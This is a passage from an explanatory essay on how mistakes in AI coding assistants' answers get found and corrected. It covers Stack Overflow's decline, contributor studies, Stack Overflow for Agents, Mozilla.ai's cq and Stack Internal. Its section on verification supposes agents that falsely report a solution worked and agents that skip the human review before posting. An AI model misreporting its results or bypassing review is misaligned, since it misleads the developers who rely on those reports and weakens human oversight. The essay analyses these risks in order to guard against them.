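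Experts could also concentrate on cases where the other reviewers disagree. In Kohli's main test, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 cases, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. An expert who read only those cases would miss the other 29 errors, where all nine models agreed. A developer should therefore also send experts a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. At the error rate of Kohli's unanimous cases, a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors.

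## Public records that later readers can correct

People can correct only the answers they can see. A Stack Overflow answer stays at one web address, where strangers can find it through a search engine and write an objection underneath. An assistant usually replies in a private conversation, so the user is normally the only person who could notice a mistake. The assistant may give the same wrong reply to thousands of other people.

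Suppose a command damages files on one computer in 1,000, and 10,000 people run it. About ten of them will lose files. On a public page, the first of the ten can leave a warning for everyone who arrives later. In private chats, each of the ten sees only one failure, may blame their own computer, and can't warn the other nine.

A public record also lets outsiders study how corrections happen. Stack Overflow published copies of its database, so researchers could measure comments, edits and votes on the site. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, point out that conversations with a privately owned model belong to its owner. Outsiders therefore can't usually tell how often an assistant's users find errors, or whether anybody fixes them.

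### The move from forums to assistants

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reduced posting on Stack Overflow. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months, but they had already been falling by about 7,000 a year. The researchers therefore compared the site with four others where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

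Suppose that posts on the other sites fell from 9,000 to 8,000 over the same months, leaving 89 per cent. Stack Overflow kept 67 per cent of its posts. Dividing 67 by 89 gives 75 per cent, so Stack Overflow would have lost a quarter of its posts relative to the other sites. The study's actual estimate after six months was also a quarter. The researchers consider this a lower bound because some people on the other sites probably used ChatGPT too.

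The missing posts included good ones. Votes per post hardly changed, and both beginners and experts posted less. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. Easy, accessible knowledge declined first, while more complex and less common knowledge persisted.

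The decline has since become much steeper. Mozilla.ai, an AI company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, reports 3,862 questions for December 2025 in *cq*, the 2026 announcement of its own service for agents. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), the site's public data show 1,304 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014. In late October, *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a blog written by an AI, put the monthly number below 1,000.

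The 2024 estimate covers only the first six months, so it can't show how much of the later fall AI caused. Huxiu also blames strict moderation, which drove newcomers away years before ChatGPT. But in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, and 70 per cent said they asked an AI when they needed an answer. Another 16 per cent said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before.

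Most developers don't trust AI output unconditionally. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has these answers from 14,304 people:

| How far respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
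| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The company adds up the answers that express some trust, gets more than 87 per cent, and calls this a huge increase from 31 per cent the previous year. The comparison may not be fair, because these options are about when people trust AI, and someone who trusts it only for low-risk tasks might have answered "no" to a general question about trust.

The largest group relies on checking, which catches faults that show up quickly but not hidden ones, such as code that accepts every certificate. The results also stay private, so if a thousand developers receive the same faulty code, each has to discover the fault separately.

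### Who is left to object

Correcting a public page still takes people who can spot mistakes, and some evidence suggests that experts are leaving. In July 2026 TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reported that the best contributors were leaving Stack Overflow "in droves". The article is based on *When Effort Stops Signalling*, a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) gives a fuller account of the paper.

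Ching followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. Less established contributors tended to leave first, but after 2022 high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate and steadily closed the gap. This result is less dramatic than TechRadar's headline, and it concerns departures rather than the quality of answers. Ching's explanation is that experts stop contributing when their work no longer stands out from a chatbot's. This is plausible, but data on who left and when can't establish why they left.

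According to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026), a study of seven Stack Exchange communities found that committed regulars had barely changed their behaviour, but that the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half on the sites where AI answers questions best. Losing newcomers will also leave a site with fewer experts later. The study's communities and measures differ from Ching's, so both results could be right.

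Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared Stack Overflow users in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. They classed people as "producers" if they had posted at least ten times in the first year and at least 80 per cent of their posts were answers. Producers, who made up 2.2 per cent of users, posted fewer answers after the release, but askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mainly asked questions began to answer more. Their answers became more similar to GPT-3.5's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

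Human answers can still be valuable when there are fewer of them. Helic and Santos (2025) also argue in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* that the crowd's answers matter. But if established answerers write less while others post more AI-like answers, there is more to check and less expert effort to check it.

### Why an archive needs visitors

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow responded to reports that the site was dead. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the response, in which the company's senior vice-president of community argues that critics mistake a change in how people access knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge. Developers may now get an answer from an AI tool, but the knowledge may still have come from someone who posted it on the site. The company also reports that developers ask more advanced questions and use the site to verify AI answers.

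Old answers are still online and models continue to use them, but people who receive one through an assistant may never open the page where they could report that it no longer works. Passing visitors write most of an answer's late comments, and without them, mistakes in the archive can go uncorrected.

*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) models how such an archive shrinks. In each period, the archive gains new answers and loses a fixed share of its useful content, for instance because software changes. It stops shrinking when gains equal losses. AI reduces the gains because people solve problems privately instead of posting them, and because potential answerers find their own work more rewarding than volunteering.

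In a simplified version with invented numbers, each contributor answers at most one question per period and the archive loses 10 per cent of its content:

| Situation | Questions | Contributors | Share answered | New answers | Size at which the archive settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 800 | 8,000 |
| Half the questions go to private chats | 500 | 800 | 100% | 500 | 5,000 |
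| Many contributors leave as well | 500 | 300 | 60% | 300 | 3,000 |

In Sun's own, more detailed model, only novel problems add to the archive, and contributors can decline to answer. A large archive also improves the AI tools that draw people away from it.

In Sun's theoretical model, encouraging people to publish solutions they reached with AI makes up for the problems people solve privately, but it doesn't bring back contributors. The model covers answering, but the same limit probably applies to correction, because publishing more AI solutions doesn't supply people to test them. Several companies now want AI agents to do some of that testing.

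### Stack Overflow for Agents

In June 2026 Stack Overflow released a beta version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a public exchange that coding agents use through an API, an interface for programs. The company's reasoning is that an agent in San Francisco may spend 20 minutes solving a problem that another agent in London solved five minutes earlier. When a session ends, the solution is usually lost. The service is supposed to work like this:

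1. An agent searches the exchange before attempting unfamiliar work.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows the draft to the person directing it.
3. After publication, other agents and developers who try the solution report whether it worked, what they had to change, and under which conditions.
4. Their reports, votes and replies accumulate around the original post.

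An agent can post a question, a "TIL" ("today I learned") or a "blueprint". A TIL records what went wrong, what the agent tried, what worked and why. A blueprint describes a design that people can reuse in many systems, so the company sets a higher standard for it.

Users earn reputation for verifying posts rather than creating them. This gives people a reason to do the checking that the original site did not reward.

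The reports can also record the conditions under which an answer works. If one agent posts the `sed -i` command, another can report the extra argument it needed on macOS, so the next agent learns which version suits its computer. The company intends to show such differences instead of selecting a single correct answer.

Each agent belongs to a person who signs in with a Stack Overflow account, and its record affects that person's reputation, so someone is accountable for bad posts. The human review before publication may be a weaker safeguard. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* describes approval as a requirement, but in Stack Overflow's announcement it is an instruction in the file that tells agents how to use the service. An agent could skip the review if nothing else enforces it, and a busy person could approve a draft without running the code.

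### Can agents verify each other's answers?

In *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, Goncalovelosa explains that an agent can report that a solution worked as written, worked with changes, or didn't work. These reports count for more than votes, which the Stack Overflow instructions reserve for judgements made while reading. Readers can therefore tell whether others tried a solution or merely liked it, whereas a forum score combines the two.

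But Goncalovelosa warns that agents can imagine that something worked. An agent's report could be more reliable if it included the test results, software versions and a link to the code. Even an honest agent that runs its tests may miss a fault. For example, it could truthfully report that code worked as written even though the code accepts every certificate, including invalid ones.

Suppose an agent reports success for 95 per cent of sound solutions and 40 per cent of faulty ones. One confirmation then multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and three independent confirmations multiply them by about 13. But if the three agents use the same model and run the same tests, the second and third confirmations may add almost no evidence. Points for verification could also attract users who have their agents confirm many posts without much checking.

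The company expects verification and accountability to keep bad data out, but its announcement includes no measurements of accuracy. Its instructions to agents more cautiously describe the trust summaries as a way to decide what to look at first, not a guarantee. To measure accuracy, independent testers could copy the service, add posts with known faults, and let different agents use them. They would need to record how many agents adopted each fault, how many confirmed it, and how long it took one to object. They should include faults that pass ordinary tests, since obvious ones alone would make the service look safer than it is.

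Early figures show activity but give little evidence of quality. The Stack Overflow front page listed 172 agents, 144 posts and 61 votes around 12 June. About three days later, the counts had reached 275 agents, 242 posts and 191 votes. That was less than one vote per post, and the page didn't show how many solutions agents had verified. TILs made up 71 per cent of the posts and questions only 12 per cent.

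EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported in October that agents were being created up to ten times faster after the release of a ChatGPT plugin. It gives no totals, and a registered agent may not be used. The preference for TILs seems to have lasted, since the notes to PHP Architect's December 2026 interview, *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, describe agents as using TILs and blueprints more than questions and answers.

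### The community's objections

Many of Stack Overflow's established users disliked the idea. When Goncalovelosa looked at the announcement on the company's discussion site, it had a score of −48, and all twelve answers were critical. In the most popular answer, which had 70 upvotes, one respondent asked how the company would make money from agents, which don't look at advertisements. Another respondent pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service prohibited AI agents from using the platform.

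These votes don't measure how well the service works, and some of the hostility came from earlier disputes, including a moderators' strike and the company's agreement to license data to OpenAI. But one objection is relevant to correcting answers. According to Goncalovelosa, posts on the new service don't have the Creative Commons licence that the original site uses. An open licence lets outsiders copy a record, audit it and keep it available if the company stops maintaining it. Without one, the company has much more control over who can check the record and for how long.

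### Two other shared records

Mozilla.ai began building cq in March 2026 with a similar purpose but made the software open source. An agent queries cq before unfamiliar work and proposes anything new it learns. Other agents confirm entries that work and flag those that are out of date. In Mozilla.ai's example, a payment service returns an HTTP success status even when it refuses a request, and puts the error in the text of the reply. An agent that finds this in cq can allow for it before writing any code.

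Mozilla.ai wants confirmations from several agents working on different software projects to carry more weight than one model's guess. Different projects are useful because they expose a solution to different conditions. The March version of cq was a working prototype, and its ideas for confidence scores and reputation still needed development. Mozilla.ai's announcement doesn't include results showing that cq makes agents more accurate.

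Stack Internal serves a single company. Sun Media's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026) describes the trust scores that Stack Overflow added to Stack Internal. Each score reflects where the information came from, how recent it is, the expertise behind it, whether other sources agree, and whether a person has confirmed it. An AI agent can use a low score as a reason to check further or ask for help. The system also flags contradictions and can find and message a suitable expert.

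| | Stack Overflow for Agents | cq | Stack Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see an entry | The public | One user, a team or the public, depending on the store | People and agents in one company, subject to permissions |
| Where entries come from | Agents, with human review | Agents, with a tool for human review | Company documents, chats and staff |
| What raises trust | Reports from those who tried the solution | Confirmations by other agents | Source, age, expertise, agreement and human confirmation |
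| How errors come to light | Failure reports, votes and replies | Flags from other agents | Conflict flags and experts |

An analyst quoted by Sun Media forecasts that the trust scores will reduce supervision and rework. But a single score can hide important differences. An expert's recent, untested note might score the same as an old one that five teams have confirmed. An agent needs to know which it has, because it should test the first and check whether the second is out of date.

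Stack Internal's users are identifiable, so a question can be sent to the engineer responsible for a system, who may know about a change that no outside model could have learned. But outsiders can't see the record, so a mistaken belief shared throughout the company may survive for years.

### From the next search to the next model

All three services can help an agent that searches them, but they don't change the agent's underlying model, so an agent that doesn't search may still use the outdated `compiler.parse`.

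Stack Overflow offers the new record to AI laboratories for training and evaluation, because it contains real failures together with the fixes that developers used. This is a reasonable idea, but a post is not yet a training example. A developer would have to add several things:

- **The original failure.** The developer needs the task, the model's wrong answer, and the model's name and version. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the current model still makes the mistake.
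- **A repeatable check.** Someone has to rebuild the conditions, confirm that the old answer fails, and confirm that the new one works. An agent's report of success isn't enough.
- **The limits of the fix.** The training set should include cases where the old answer remains correct.
- **Tests kept out of training.** These should cover different wordings of the problem.
- **A link back to the post.** If somebody later shows that the fix was wrong, the developer must be able to find every training example and test based on it.

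The last requirement is the closest to a forum edit, but the developer would still have to withdraw the bad example, train again, and test whether the error was gone. A search service could warn agents in the meantime.

A shared record also contains only failures that somebody noticed. A TIL describes a problem that an agent found and usually solved, so it misses faults that emerge after the session ends. To find those, the developer would need later feedback, such as crash reports and security fixes.

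### Pooling errors from private chats

An assistant's developer already has records of many more failures than a public exchange is likely to collect. When a user writes "that deleted the wrong files", the conversation contains the request, the bad answer and the complaint. If the developer compared such conversations, it could find that the same command had caused problems for ten people, publish a warning and correct later models.

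The most serious objection is privacy. A conversation about broken code may contain passwords, customers' details or a company's unreleased product. Removing names isn't always enough, because an unusual error message or piece of code can identify a company. Similar concerns arise within a single firm: an engineer at the supermarket chain H-E-B, quoted by Sun Media, warns that importing private chats and documents could leak confidential information if the permissions are wrong. An analyst in the same report adds that such chats can contain speculation and errors.

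Developers can often describe a technical failure without publishing the conversation. To report the `sed -i` problem, they need the command, the operating system and a made-up file, but nothing from the user's own files. They could ask the user's permission, have a program write a minimal example, and publish it only after reproducing the failure on a clean computer. This would be much harder for a fault that appears only in one company's private software. Developers would also have to delay publishing a security flaw until the affected people could repair their systems.

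Checking complaints costs money too. If an assistant received 100,000 complaints in a month and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or a month of full-time work for roughly 100 people. Software could group similar complaints and run the simpler tests, but many complaints would be mistaken, and some people might submit false ones to make a model reject correct answers. The developer also has a commercial reason not to publicise its product's errors, so outsiders would need some way to check what it had left out.

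Requiring several reports before publication would reduce privacy risks and false alarms, but it would also hide rare faults. With a minimum of 20 reports, the developer would never publish the warning about the command that damaged ten people's files. For rare faults, it would be better to publish a single report once the developer has reproduced the failure with invented data.
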